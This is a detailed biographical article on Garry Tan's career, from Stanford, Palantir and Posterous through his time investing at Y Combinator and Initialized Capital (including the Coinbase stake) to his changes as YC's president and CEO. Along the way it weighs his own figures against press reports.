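# Garry Tan: career from Stanford and Posterous to president and CEO of Y Combinator

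## Stanford, Microsoft, Palantir and Posterous, 1999 to 2013

Garry Tan (born 1981) is an engineer, designer and investor who became president and chief executive of Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds early-stage startups, in January 2023. Before that, he worked at Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir, co-founded the blogging service Posterous, was a partner at Y Combinator for about five years, and ran a venture capital firm, Initialized Capital. He also has a large following on YouTube and X. Most of the record of his twenties comes from talks and interviews he gave more than ten years later. Press reports and other people's accounts are plentiful only from Posterous onward.

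Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston and two colleagues founded Y Combinator (YC) in 2005. YC is an accelerator, a programme that gives very young companies money, advice and introductions for a few months in return for shares. It takes startups in groups called batches and labels each by season and year, so S08 means summer 2008. A batch ends with Demo Day, when the startups present to investors. Many startups hope to leave with a seed investment, the first outside money a startup raises, usually before it has much revenue. Later, larger rounds are named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). In each round the company issues new shares, so existing shareholders end up with a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution.

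### Stanford and Microsoft

Tan studied computer systems engineering at Stanford from 1999 to 2003. In Stanford eCorner's *Unconventional Advice for Founders* (2023), a talk to students, he describes several setbacks at Stanford. In his first year, he and two friends tried to start a company that would trade advertising banners between websites, but the venture capitalists who read their one-page plan thought the team was too young. The university later rejected him for an entrepreneurship fellowship and a master's programme in computer science.

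Tan had earned money building websites since he was 14, but in 2003, after the dotcom crash, he believed the web was finished. He wanted to join a startup but found almost none, so he went to Microsoft as a program manager, deciding how features should work and seeing them through with the engineers. He worked on ActiveSync, which copied data between a PC and a handheld device running Windows Mobile. His part of it was a set of check boxes in a menu that hardly anyone opened. He spent his salary on a good apartment and a new car while he still had student debt, and now tells would-be founders to treat savings as months of freedom.

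### Thiel's cheque and two years at Palantir

Two friends from Tan's Stanford fraternity, Joe Lonsdale and Stephen Cohen, were meanwhile starting Palantir, which would sell software to intelligence agencies. Peter Thiel, who had recently sold the payments company PayPal, was backing them. They flew Tan down from Seattle for dinner at Thiel's French restaurant in San Francisco. Thiel asked what Microsoft paid him, wrote a personal cheque for a year's salary and told him to cash it and resign. The offer included about 1% of Palantir. Tan turned it down before the main course, explaining that he had health insurance and might be promoted to level 60 at Microsoft the next year.

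The story relies on Tan's own account. Business Insider's *Y Combinator CEO on leaving Palantir* (2023) reports that Thiel did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Tan has given the sum as $70,000, $72,000 and $74,000. Business Insider places the dinner in 2003, but Tan said 2004 in his Stanford talk. Such small differences are normal in a story told many times over twenty years, and they hardly affect its point.

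Tan calculates the cost of the refusal as 1% of Palantir's value. A valuation of $20 billion gives $200 million, the figure in the title of his YouTube video about the dinner. At Stanford in 2023, he cited a valuation of $36 billion, which gives $360 million, and told the students that the loss moved between $350 million and $500 million from day to day.

The $360 million figure is close to the most Tan could have given up that evening. It assumes that a 1% stake at the start would still have been 1% two decades later, but Palantir raised money many times before it listed its shares in 2020, and each round diluted the early holders. If dilution had halved the stake, it would have been worth $180 million. The figure also assumes that Tan would have kept every share and stayed long enough to earn them all. Startups usually release such shares over about four years, and when Tan did join Palantir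 he left after two. The figure also doesn't subtract the stake he received when he joined, which he put at roughly 0.25% in the Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024), so by refusing he lost at most three quarters of the 1% stake. Tan has also speculated that he might have bargained for five times as much, which would put the loss above a billion dollars, but by his own account the offer was 1%.

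Tan changed his mind about a year later. By then, Lonsdale and Cohen had persuaded Bob McGrew, a close friend of the group, to leave his computer science doctorate. When Tan visited the office, they asked him to run a new financial analysis software business, and he says he quit Microsoft the next day. He joined Palantir in 2005 as its tenth employee, worked as a designer, engineer and engineering manager, and drew the company's logo.

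Tan says he left Palantir in 2007 because he owned so little of it. Palantir had tried to hire the founders of ZumoDrive, an early YC startup, but they refused to give up their company, though YC had put only about $15,000 into it. Tan's colleagues thought the founders were chumps. Tan was working 16 to 18 hours a day and sometimes sleeping in the office nap room. He told the Economic Club of Washington, D.C., that one night he realized the founders owned 93% of their company while he owned a quarter of one percent of Palantir. He gives a less flattering account in the Stanford eCorner talk, where he says he "rage quit" Palantir and left most of his early jobs the same way, every couple of years.

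### Posterous

For a while Tan worked by day as a designer at a friend's startup and took $200 photography jobs from Craigslist. In the evenings he wrote code with Sachin Agarwal, another fraternity brother, who was an engineer on Apple's video-editing software. Agarwal had bought an iPhone and found it surprisingly hard to publish pictures from it. According to his September 2011 talk, recorded in ZURB's *Posterous Turns Into Spaces*, his first version was a script that collected photos from a Gmail account and put them on his own blog. Tan built the part that hosted the posts on their own blogging platform. The name Posterous is "preposterous" without the "pre".

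Posterous users published by email, all writing to the same address. The software recognised existing users by their email address and created an account and a blog for new ones. The subject and text became a blog entry, and attachments were converted to suit the web, so that several photos became a gallery, for example. Posterous could also copy the entry to the user's accounts on other sites, up to 26 of them by November 2010, according to Engadget (2010). Agarwal admitted that the best-loved features were accidents. There was a single address because he did not know how to set up a mail server, and no registration because he did not want to build a sign-up page.

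Tan thinks his photographs of Startup School, a YC event at Stanford, got him and Agarwal into YC. While they were applying, he photographed Graham and the other speakers, published the pictures through Posterous and linked to them on Hacker News, YC's discussion site. YC interviewed the pair and then gave them a place in S08. Tan recalls the terms as $15,000 for two founders, or $18,000 for three, in return for 7% of the company. The $15,000 investment valued Posterous at about $214,000.

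The technology site TechCrunch introduced the service that summer, claiming in its headline that it was simpler than Tumblr, a blogging service launched the year before. Tan says the story stayed at the top of the site's home page all weekend and brought about 10,000 sign-ups. Marco Arment, Tumblr's lead developer, mocked the story in *Sad Trombone beats Tumblr for simplicity* (2008), a parody about a startup whose entire product is a play button. Tan later came to think the comparison, though useful at the launch, had led the company to focus on the wrong contest.

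Posterous grew quickly for two years. Vator's *Blogging platform Posterous pulls in $4.4M* (2010) reported that in March 2010 the company claimed 12 million unique visitors a month and growth of 30% in each month of 2009. That rate compounds to about 23-fold in a year, so Tan's recollection of tenfold annual growth may be an understatement. In *YC Founders at Work Interview* (June 2010), Alexis Ohanian called Posterous one of the most popular startups YC had funded. YC ran its own blog on Posterous.

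The founders of Posterous closed their first round, from individual investors, on the day the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. By early 2010 they had raised $740,000, and in March Redpoint Ventures led a $4.4 million Series A. Y Combinator's announcement of that round lists a third founder, Brett Gibson. Posterous raised a $5 million Series B in September 2011, according to Neowin's *Posterous secures $5,000,000 in funding*. The three sums total $10.14 million, which matches the figure of about $10 million in later reports.

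### Why Posterous stalled

When Agarwal spoke in September 2011, the service had about 15 million unique visitors a month, up from 12 million in March 2010. That is a rise of a quarter in eighteen months, or a little over 1% a month, where the company had once claimed 30%. Tan's statement that growth "completely flatlined" in 2010 therefore looks broadly right. But Agarwal said in the ZURB talk that traffic "exploded" after the company launched Groups, a tool for private sharing, at the end of 2010. Both men could be correct if the flat stretch came in the second half of 2010, just before Groups. In that case, since traffic only reached 15 million, the rapid growth must have been brief, or traffic must first have dropped well below 12 million. Agarwal also said that the company needed to find a way to grow an order of magnitude faster, which suggests that the service was not booming.

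Tan's best-known explanation for the end of Posterous's growth is Instagram, which appeared in October 2010. He argues that Posterous had grown because the iPhone was new and had no really good app for posting photos, which Instagram then provided. At first, Instagram users could also send their pictures to Posterous. Chris Sacca, an investor in Posterous, emailed the founders to ask what they thought of Instagram, and before Tan could answer, his co-founder replied that it was bad. Tan says growth ended at about that time. Engadget's interview with Agarwal from the following month gives Tan's explanation some support. Asked why anyone needed a Posterous iPhone app when email worked so well, Agarwal still described a publishing tool, citing extra control and options such as private posts and multiple sites.

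Tumblr's growth is hard to reconcile with this account, because Instagram users could send their photos there too. The audience-measurement firm comScore counted 13.4 million American visitors to Tumblr in July 2011, more than three times as many as a year earlier. MarTech's *Tumblr Traffic Has Doubled In Last Year, Search Visits Up 200 Percent* reported that the number had doubled to 26.9 million by July 2012. Posterous's own count was not limited to the United States, so the growth rates can be compared directly but the totals cannot. People were still interested in easy blogging after Instagram arrived, but they were doing it elsewhere. The timing is also a problem, since Tan stopped working at Posterous around the end of 2010 and so had only about three months to watch Instagram take its users.

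A second explanation, which fits Tumblr's success better, is that Posterous never chose between being a platform and being a network. Peter Fenton of the venture firm Benchmark once asked the founders which it was. A platform, like Squarespace, charges people for a good website. A network, like Instagram, is free and grows because users come to see one another. Tan and Agarwal answered "both", which Tan now regards as the central mistake. They were afraid to charge because it might slow growth, and they spent time on custom designs and domain names that did not help a network grow. The company's statements in 2010 support his view. Vator quoted its ambition to be the place for posting anything, "private or public, group or individual". Every account was free then, and the company promised paid ones for later that year. Tumblr let its users follow one another's blogs from a common dashboard,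 and it grew as a network.

Agarwal made a similar complaint. He said that new visitors in 2011 found two products, sites and groups, and could not tell which they wanted. Each new feature had also added a button, until a page had about 50, which confused newcomers even though existing users were happy. He called it a huge mistake that the company had done no user testing in its first three years. His remedy differed from both of Tan's. He rebuilt the product around private sharing and relaunched it as Posterous Spaces in September 2011. Poynter's *What happened to Posterous & the lessons for journalists* called this a good idea, but one that Facebook had already had in 2010.

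The two founders agree most closely about technical debt, the problems that build up when code is written in a hurry. Tan says that he hired too few engineers and that the debt was enormous by 2010. Agarwal, speaking within a year of Tan's departure and with no reason to help his case, said that the code was hard to maintain and ran on components two years out of date. A board member had warned that unless they upgraded, nobody would want to work there within six months. The rebuild took most of 2011. Technical debt is the best supported of the explanations, but it explains slow improvement more directly than it explains a loss of new users, since many services have grown despite bad code.

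Tan says that he avoided conflict with his co-founder Agarwal. When they disagreed, he would water down his own view by half, call it a compromise, and eventually blow up. One of Tan's first direct reports told Agarwal that Tan was the worst manager he had ever had. Tan and Agarwal later went eight to ten years without speaking, but are now friends again. Agarwal's public remarks from the time do not mention the quarrel. He told the founding story at ZURB largely in the first person singular, and in Vator's *Sachin Agarwal* he advises founders that they must have some balance between work and life. The account of the conflict therefore comes from Tan, and it is uncertain whether the conflict began before or after the company stalled. Tan says that rapid growth had hidden the flaws in the relationship, which suggests that the open trouble followed the stall. Bad compromises may still have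 helped to cause the stall, and the answer "both" to Fenton's question sounds like such a compromise.

By late 2010 Tan could not sleep or eat and was breaking out in fevers. He describes this as burnout and says he resigned partly for his health. He had already been working long hours when Xconomy interviewed him for *Y Combinator Startup Posterous Raises Round, Launches Group Blog Feature* at about five in the morning in San Francisco, just before he went to bed. The Verge Today's *Posterous is shutting down tomorrow here are the best alternatives* attributed his exit to disappointment with the company's change of direction, while TechCrunch's *Posterous Finds A Home In The Arms Of Twitter* (2012) described founders leaving for better opportunities. His illness, his conflict with his partner and his doubts about the new plan could all have contributed. He left day-to-day work around the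 end of 2010 and went to YC as a designer in residence. The Spaces relaunch and the sale of the company came after he left.

### The sale, the shutdown and Posthaven

Twitter bought Posterous on 12 March 2012. Nineteen days earlier, Posterous had assured a user by email that it had "absolutely no plans to sell", according to The Next Web's *Posterous 19 days ago* (2012). Twitter wanted the company for its staff. CNNMoney's *Why Twitter bought Tumblr's biggest rival, Posterous* (2012) reported that the 21 employees moved to other projects and that Agarwal became a product manager.

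Neither side disclosed the price. TechCrunch guessed at the time that the deal was a soft landing for talented employees. Later accounts, including Business Insider's, put the price at $20 million, and Tan did not correct his interviewer at the Economic Club of Washington, D.C., who repeated that figure. Asked whether he might have got $200 million by waiting, he said probably not. If $20 million is right, the buyer paid about twice what investors had put in, a respectable result but a small one by venture capital standards. That price would also undermine the calculation Tan made in the nap room. At the $36 billion valuation he cited in 2023, an undiluted 0.25% of Palantir would be worth $90 million, more than four times the price of all of Posterous.

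Twitter and Posterous had promised ample notice of any change. In February 2013 Agarwal announced that Posterous would close on 30 April. The Next Web's *Posterous shuttering for good on April 30th to focus on Twitter* (2013) reported that Tan and Gibson had a replacement ready, Posthaven, which charged $5 a month and which Tan said would never shut down. Its importer copied users' posts and comments and kept the old web addresses working. Posthaven had saved 850,000 posts by late March, according to *Posthaven Launches In Public Beta, Has Saved 850K Posts* (2013).

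In a statement quoted in Torque's *Fascinating how blog platforms come and go, right?*, the founders wrote that they were glad about what the sale had meant for the team and investors but "bummed" to lose something they believed should last forever. Posthaven was a paid platform, which Posterous had never quite become, and had no outside growth target to meet. Tan told The Verge Today that he could not guarantee it would last forever, but he promised to keep it running for his lifetime. Polina Marinova reported in *Former Y Combinator Partner Garry Tan on What Too Many Startups Get Wrong* (2016) that Tan went back to work on Posthaven that year, after his first period at YC. Its home page still carried the promise that nobody would ever buy it or close it.

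## Investing at Y Combinator and Initialized Capital, 2011 to 2022

Tan went to YC while recovering from burnout at Posterous, turning down bigger jobs. By his account, Airbnb wanted him to run special projects, and Pinterest, then about ten people, wanted him to head its design team. YC offered him $20,000 to $30,000 a year to work 15 to 20 hours a week as its designer in residence. The job was to help startups in the winter 2011 batch design their products, and it soon took more than 20 hours a week.

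Accounts of when Tan joined Y Combinator (YC) range from December 2010 to some time after March 2012, mainly because he joined twice. *Posterous Founder Leaves Startup, Goes to Y Combinator as Design Guru* (HostMDS, 2011) reported the first move in January 2011, so December 2010 may be when he agreed to it. On 23 January 2012, *Welcome Garry and Aaron* (Ohanian, 2012) announced that YC had recruited him full time as a partner. His official YC profile, *Garry Tan*, combines the two jobs and lists him as a partner from 2011 to 2015. *Welcome Home, Garry Tan* (Ralston, 2022) says he became a partner after Twitter bought Posterous, but the sale came seven weeks after Ohanian's announcement.

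### What a YC partner did

Partners chose the startups and then advised them. Anyone could apply through a form on YC's website. Tan says he read at most about 1,000 applications in one cycle, and according to his profile, he has read more than 6,000 in total. Partners voted in a system that Graham had built, where a vote of "infinity" guaranteed an interview. Interviews lasted about ten minutes. During the batch, founders came to partners' office hours for advice. Mittal and Steiner (2017), in *Work on Startups Early In Life, Get Technical If You’re Not*, recall a scramble to get into Tan's queue.

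Tan says founders in office hours needed either more belief in their idea, so that they could sell it and hire for it, or a warning about whatever was about to kill the company. In 2017 he told Mittal and Steiner that trouble between co-founders destroyed more YC companies than anything else. But later he went through a spreadsheet of the startups he had worked with since 2012 and concluded that the most common cause of failure was making something people did not want.

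He also built YC's Demo Day website and Bookface, an internal social network and forum for founders that YC was still using in 2022. When Kevin Hale became a partner in May 2013, Y Combinator's *Welcome Kevin, Michael, Steve, Dalton, and Andrew* (2013) described Hale and Tan as its two designer partners.

According to a CV collected by Lessie AI, Tan helped more than 700 startups over ten batches. YC ran ten batches from winter 2011 to summer 2015. The average of about 70 startups a batch is close to the roughly 75 that presented in summer 2012, so the total probably includes nearly every startup YC funded in those years, whether or not Tan was its main adviser.

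### Initialized Capital

In 2011 Tan, Ohanian and Harj Taggar set up a venture firm, Initialized Capital, to invest in promising YC startups. Taggar was also a YC partner, and Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, was YC's ambassador. In Newcomer's *The Golden Ticket*, Tan calls the three "the young, poor YC partners" who had run out of their own money to invest. They raised a fund from limited partners, the outside investors who supply most of a venture fund's money and receive most of its profit. The firm was a side project at first. In 2018 Tan told King, of the news channel Cheddar, that it used to buy less than 1% of a company and had since realised it could buy 10% to 20%.

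| Fund | Announced | Size | Tan's position at YC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2011–12 | $7 million | Designer in residence, then partner |
| Second | August 2013 | $39 million | Partner |
| Third | 2016 | $115 million | None |
| Fourth | October 2018 | $225 million | None |
| Fifth | August 2020 | $230 million | None |
| Two further funds | December 2021 | $700 million together | None |

Some accounts give $125 million for the third fund. Mittal and Steiner's figure of $160 million under management in January 2017 fits the smaller number, which brings the first three funds to $161 million. The funds in the table total about $1.3 billion. The firm had $3.2 billion in assets by 2022, so much of the $3.2 billion probably came from growth in the value of the shares it held.

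For almost four years Tan was both a YC partner and an investor in YC's startups. He left YC in November 2015 and has said little about why. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, had become YC's president in 2014, and Tan recalls deciding some time later that YC was "the institution". He jokes that his departure could have been another rage quit, but adds that by then he had a good therapist and an executive coach. Ralston says Tan left to concentrate on Initialized. The timing supports this, because within a year the firm had raised a fund three times the size of its last one. Neither Tan nor Ralston describes a quarrel with Altman. By leaving, Tan gave up access to YC's applications. He has said that he learned to invest by reading thousands of them, and that an ordinary venture investor can look closely at only dozens of companies a year.

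### The Coinbase investment

In March 2012 Brian Armstrong, an engineer at Airbnb, emailed Tan 0.05 bitcoin, then worth about 23 cents, using a prototype called BitBank. Armstrong wanted advice on finding a co-founder. Tan told the podcast Getting2Alpha that he knew of Armstrong through Sift, an anti-fraud startup Tan had funded. Armstrong was Sift's best customer and had stayed up until 2 a.m. debugging its software. Tan had also tried to buy bitcoin and found it a terrible experience. Armstrong joined Y Combinator's summer 2012 batch and renamed his company Coinbase.

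Initialized made two $50,000 investments in Coinbase in 2012 and added $200,000 in early 2013, so two thirds of what people usually call a 2012 investment came the next year. By then Coinbase was selling out of bitcoin, and Tan had seen that there was demand for the product. Tan told Newcomer that the $200,000 would convert into shares at a discount to the Series A price.

Coinbase listed its shares on 14 April 2021. Forbes reported that Initialized had turned $300,000 into a stake worth $680 million, and *Following Coinbase's direct listing, Initialized Capital expands with a new partner* (Shen, 2021) gave the same figures. They imply a multiple of almost 2,300, which is too high because the $680 million includes shares that Initialized bought later. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Forbes calculated that the original $300,000 had become 0.66% of Coinbase, worth $565 million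 at the first day's closing price. Initialized bought more shares in 2015 and 2018, which raised its total investment to $1.3 million and its stake to 0.8%. The original $300,000 therefore grew about 1,900-fold, the later $1 million about 115-fold, and the two together about 520-fold.

Tan gave a much larger figure in Initialized Capital's *I funded Coinbase in 2012* (2021). He wrote that the $300,000 had become more than $2.4 billion, a return of 6,000 times, though $2.4 billion is 8,000 times $300,000. The title of his YouTube video about the investment says $2 billion. In the post, Tan assumed that Coinbase was worth $100 billion and did not say how much of it Initialized owned. At that valuation, $2.4 billion would be 2.4% of the company, three times the 0.8% stake Forbes reported, which would be worth $800 million. Newcomer, also assuming $100 billion, put the stake in the "high nine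 digits", which agrees with Forbes. Tan may have left out dilution, as he did when working out what refusing Palantir had cost him, but the post shows no calculation. Fortune (2021) repeated the $2.4 billion the day after the listing. The Forbes figures are better evidence because they start from a stated shareholding and a market price. Tan did not receive all the money himself, as he told Shen that Initialized had passed most of the shares to its limited partners at the listing.

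The $300,000 was about 4% of the $7 million first fund, assuming it all came from that fund, as the dates suggest. It grew to about 80 times the size of the whole fund, so the fund would have succeeded even if every other investment had failed. Seed investors can lose only what they put in, but their gains have no limit, so one or two companies often outweigh all the rest. Investors call this pattern a power law. In PBS's *Alexis Ohanian Discusses the Tech World and His Family* (2018), Ohanian said that for every Coinbase or Instacart, 20, 30 or 40 companies would not survive.

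Mathews (2022), in *Early-stage VC firm Initialized Capital loses last co-founder*, reports that Tan said the first fund returned nearly 60 times its limited partners' money, or about $420 million. Coinbase could account for nearly all of that. If the fund's managers kept 20% to 30% of the profit, as is common, the limited partners would have received between $400 million and $450 million from Coinbase alone.

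Tan wishes he had bought more of Coinbase. Fortune's (2021) list of the company's main shareholders shows Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, which led the Series A, with 13.9 million shares. They were worth about $4.6 billion at the close of the first day of trading, eight times as much as Initialized's seed stake.

### Skill or access

The case for Tan's skill starts with his vote on Coinbase's application. Taggar told Newcomer that the application had "a lot of red flags" because Armstrong had not left Airbnb and the partners did not really know what bitcoin was. Tan voted infinity anyway. Doubts continued after YC accepted the company. TechCrunch's writers left both Coinbase and Instacart, another first-fund investment, off their list of ten favourites from the batch. Armstrong hoped to raise $1 million after Demo Day and got about $600,000, so other investors could have taken a larger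 share. Tan tripled Initialized's investment within months. Initialized also backed companies that never went through YC, such as Opendoor and Patreon, both of which reached valuations of $1 billion or more.

Forbes also put Tan on its Midas List, an annual ranking of venture investors. On his YouTube channel, Tan says he made the list every year from 2019 to 2022. Accounts that say he first made it in 2018 are probably counting that year's Brink List, Forbes's list of up-and-coming investors. He ranked 21st in 2019, according to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Initialized Capital*, and 35th in 2021, according to ChainCatcher's *Coinbase early investor Garry* (2021). The ranking is based on the size of investors' results, regardless of how they achieved them, so it adds little to the argument about skill.

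The argument that Tan's record reflects access is that YC had already done much of the selection. Tan estimates that 5.4% of the startups YC funded between 2010 and 2015 became unicorns. In 2024 he told the Economic Club of Washington, D.C., that the rate 10 to 15 years earlier was 1% or 2%, though he may have meant the share that had reached $1 billion by then. According to his profile, he has advised more than 35 unicorns, equal to about 5% of the 700 startups on his CV and close to his estimate for YC as a whole.

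An investor with access to Y Combinator's summer 2012 batch would have done very well without any judgement about which startups to back. Putting $50,000 into each of the roughly 75 startups would have cost $3.75 million. At the 1,900-fold return on Initialized's seed money, the Coinbase shares alone would have been worth about $94 million, or 25 times the total investment. Coinbase brought Initialized's first fund an 80-fold gain, more than three times as much, because the fund put 4% of its money into the company instead of a little over 1%. Tan's judgement can explain only that extra weight. The comparison favours investing in every startup, however, because most batches did not contain a company as successful as Coinbase.

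Tan also knew far more about Coinbase than outside investors did. He had read the application and spent the summer working with Armstrong. Adam Draper, another early backer, picked Coinbase from a list of one-line descriptions at Demo Day and saw at most a moment of the pitch. The infinity vote is the best evidence of Tan's skill, but only a YC partner could cast one. Tan told CoinDesk (2021) that Ohanian and Taggar had also worked on the deal, so the decision was not his alone.

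Initialized's later record looks better than YC's average, but the difference may come from an incomplete count of its companies. Mathews counts 22 unicorns among companies the firm backed at the earliest stages, and more than 200 companies in its portfolio in 2022, a rate of up to 11%. The 200 were companies it was backing at that time, so the number may leave out those that had failed or been sold. The firm already had 180 in January 2017. If it had backed 400 in all, the rate would be 5.5%, almost the same as YC's.

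Returns by fund would help settle the question. Tan raised the first two funds while he worked at YC and the others after he had left, so if the later funds did well compared with other seed funds of the same years, that would suggest skill. It would also help to separate YC companies from the rest within each fund, and to recalculate each fund's return without its best investment. YC could test his skill more directly by comparing Tan's votes on all 6,000 applications with what became of the applicants. The reports on Initialized give a return only for the first fund, where Coinbase far outweighs everything else. They support the view that Tan made one excellent decision from an exceptionally good position, but they cannot show whether he could do so repeatedly.

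### The founders leave

Initialized was supposed to last for the "next 100 years", but Mathews pointed out in Fortune that none of its three founders had stayed long enough to see whether it would come close. Taggar left in 2014 to start a company and later returned to YC. Ohanian returned to Initialized full time in February 2018, but left in the summer of 2020 to invest even earlier than the seed stage and raised his own fund. Tan was the last founder to leave, and his departure to run YC was announced in August 2022. He told Mathews that running YC was the only outside job he would have taken, and that he considered it only because Initialized had the right leaders in place.

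Many venture funds have a "key man" clause, which lets limited partners ask for their money back if certain people leave. Initialized said that Ohanian's exit had not triggered one. When Mathews asked about Tan's exit, a spokeswoman said only that the firm was in close contact with its limited partners. Tan stayed on as an adviser and handed the firm over to Jen Wolf, its president, and Brett Gibson, his former co-founder at Posterous. Wolf left in October 2024, and Gibson now runs the firm as managing partner.

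## President and CEO of Y Combinator since January 2023

On 29 August 2022 Geoff Ralston, who had run YC since 2019, announced that he would step down at the end of the year and that Tan would succeed him. Ralston cited Tan's record as a YC founder, partner and investor. He also praised the kindness and communication skills of Tan, who had hundreds of thousands of YouTube followers.

Tan says that Graham asked him to come back. He told Axios in *Garry Tan is the past and future of Y Combinator* that the talks had begun only weeks earlier, and he would not say whether he had competed for the job with Michael Seibel, a long-serving YC executive. In May 2026 Tan told the music producer Rick Rubin that in 2013 Graham had taken him, Taggar and Altman to a sushi restaurant and asked who could run YC. Tan and Taggar said that only Graham could. Altman said "I could do it", and he went on to run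 YC. Tan described Altman as a rival who was sometimes "kind of a jerk" to him. But he regrets that he only wanted to get back to business software in 2014, when Altman kept talking about artificial general intelligence.

Discussing YC's size before he took over, Tan told Axios that he was "a believer in the hundreds", while some investors think that only about ten startups a year matter. Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Next Chief, Garry Tan, Is Open to Expansion* (2022) quoted his argument that a network's value is the square of the number of its members. By that formula, a network that grows by 10% gains 21% in value. Tan added that quality must stay constant, but his critics doubt that it would.

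### The end of the Continuity fund

Since 2015, YC had also run a fund called Continuity, which invested in its more mature startups. Tan cut this work back on 13 March 2023, about ten weeks into the job. In *Changes at YC*, Tan (2023) called late-stage investing "a distraction from our core mission" and announced that 17 people would lose their jobs, about a fifth of the staff according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator slashes late-stage funding and cuts 20pc of its team* (2023).

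Market conditions were another reason for YC to stop. The Information reported that investors were avoiding large late-stage deals because the value of comparable public companies had fallen. It also reported that the fund's leaders, Anu Hariharan and Ali Rowghani, planned to leave.

About ten companies wrote to YC that they were "deeply disappointed", according to Fast Company's *How Y Combinator, champion of ‘little tech,’ became the biggest machine*. Some departing partners sat on the boards of companies in the fund. The founders of those companies wanted them to stay, as is common when a fund winds down, but Tan had apparently not expected the request. Pedro Franceschi, a co-founder of the corporate card company Brex, complained about how the founders heard the news. Hariharan stayed on at Brex as a board observer.

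YC went on investing in its older startups, though. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that it was raising three linked funds, with a goal of about $2 billion. Investors had to back all three, with 10% of their money going to the first, 28% to the second and 62% to the third. The first two would pay for YC's standard investment in each new startup. The third would buy more shares in selected startups that had already been through the programme and help some of them between rounds. If YC reached its goal, the third fund would have about $1.24 billion. Continuity, the separate fund that Tan closed, had $700 million for large, late investments.

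### Silicon Valley Bank

Tan announced the layoffs three days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, where about 30% of YC's startups reportedly had money at risk. YC said the layoffs were unrelated to the collapse. According to *Y Combinator calls on Congress to act* (2023), as the bank got into trouble, Tan told founders to take any credible report of a bank's insolvency seriously and to limit their exposure to $250,000, the US deposit insurance limit. This was sound advice for each startup, but a bank run grows when many depositors follow such advice at once.

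A day later Tan called the collapse an "extinction level event for startups" that would set innovation back by ten years or more. He was a prominent signatory of a petition in which more than 5,000 founders and chief executives asked the government to help depositors but not the bank's shareholders or managers (People Matters, *Silicon Valley Bank's fall*). On 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits, so Tan's prediction was not tested.

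### San Francisco and four batches a year

In 2023 YC moved its headquarters from Mountain View to San Francisco. During the pandemic, almost half the startups in its batches had been international. In May 2024 Tan told the Economic Club of Washington, D.C., that YC now asked every startup it funded to move to San Francisco, because the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were there. Most have done so. Hamamoto (濱本), of the Japanese company TIMEWELL, classified the 236 startups in the summer 2026 batch and found that 174 were based in the city.

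Tan also increased the number of batches from two a year to four, starting with a fall batch in 2024. He told Bloomberg that YC could now fund founders "right when they start", and that investors would have more time to meet each company because each Demo Day would have fewer (*Silicon Valley's Y Combinator to Double Number of Cohorts Per Year*, 2024). *Announcing the YC Spring 2025 batch* (Caldwell, 2025) added that AI was leading more people to create startups and that YC wanted to fund them quickly. Each batch would be about half its previous size, keeping the total at about 500 startups a year.

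The total has since grown well beyond that. Hamamoto counted 631 startups across the winter, spring and summer batches of 2026, and Tan told Rubin that YC had about 800 places a year. YC reached roughly that size under Ralston in late 2021 and early 2022, when two batches in a row had about 400 startups each.

Ralston had already made most of the cut in batch size that Fast Company credits to Tan, from 403 startups to 261. The summer 2022 batch had about 250 startups, down from 414 the previous winter. Under Tan, the batches have stayed small while the total number of startups per year has returned to its peak.

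### How startups get in, and on what terms

The application consists of about 12 questions and a one-minute video. YC's partners, nearly all former YC founders, invite 3% to 4% of applicants to an interview, usually with two partners. YC typically decides the same day. Each accepted startup then works with one partner and meets with them weekly during the batch.

*Meet the YC Winter 2024 Batch* (Tan, 2024) reports that YC chose 260 startups from more than 27,000 applications, an acceptance rate of 0.96%. The table compares 2024 with the figures Tan gave Rubin in 2026. The yearly figures for 2024 are double those for the winter batch because YC was then receiving about 27,000 applications every six months.

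| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | About 54,000 | 80,000 |
| Places a year | About 520 | About 800 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.96% | 1% |
| Partners | 14 | 16 |
| New startups per partner each year | 37 | 50 |

Applications and places have grown at nearly the same pace, so YC is about as selective as it was in 2024. It is much more selective than it was about ten years earlier, when it reported accepting just under 3% of applicants for a batch of 85. The number of applications doesn't measure their quality, however, and YC works hard to attract them. Tan says that Graham's essays still bring in about a third of applicants. YC's Startup School in San Francisco, an event for would-be founders, drew 7,000 people in 2026.

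YC invests $500,000 in every startup it funds, in two parts. Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal* that $125,000 buys 7% of the company, which values it at about $1.8 million, roughly eight times what Posterous was worth on YC's terms in 2008. YC invests the other $375,000 through a "safe", a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells them at a set price. Under its safe, YC gets the best terms the startup offers any other investor before that sale. If those terms value the startup at $15 million, the $375,000 becomes 2.5% of the company, and YC owns 9.5% before dilution.

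Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, considers YC's terms normal because startups raising $500,000 in 2025 sold a median of 7%. The comparison leaves out the equity YC gets for the $375,000. In Nathoo's example, founders give up 2.5 percentage points more than the median, in effect exchanging that extra equity for YC's advice, network, and access to investors at Demo Day. That access has become more valuable, as the median startup now raises about $2.2 million around Demo Day, twice as much as when Tan took over.

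### The turn to AI

Tan reported that at least 50% of the winter 2024 startups were building around AI. TechCrunch's *The four startups from YC’s Fall batch* put the share at 87% for the 95-startup fall 2024 batch. By spring 2025 it was 90%, according to TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (2025). The AI label now covers a wide range of businesses. Hamamoto found startups selling debit cards and phone numbers to AI agents, and classed about 23% of the summer 2026 batch as working in physical industries such as robotics, semiconductors and construction.

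Tan says that YC follows the best founders, and that many of them choose AI. He compares finding a business idea to finding a way through a maze, and says that large language models have rearranged the whole maze, reopening fields such as consumer software where startups had struggled for years. The models have also attracted younger founders. Applications from people aged 18 to 22 rose by 110% in the year to spring 2025. TBPN Digest attributed the rise to a belief that superintelligence would soon lock in the dominant companies and leave no room for new ones.

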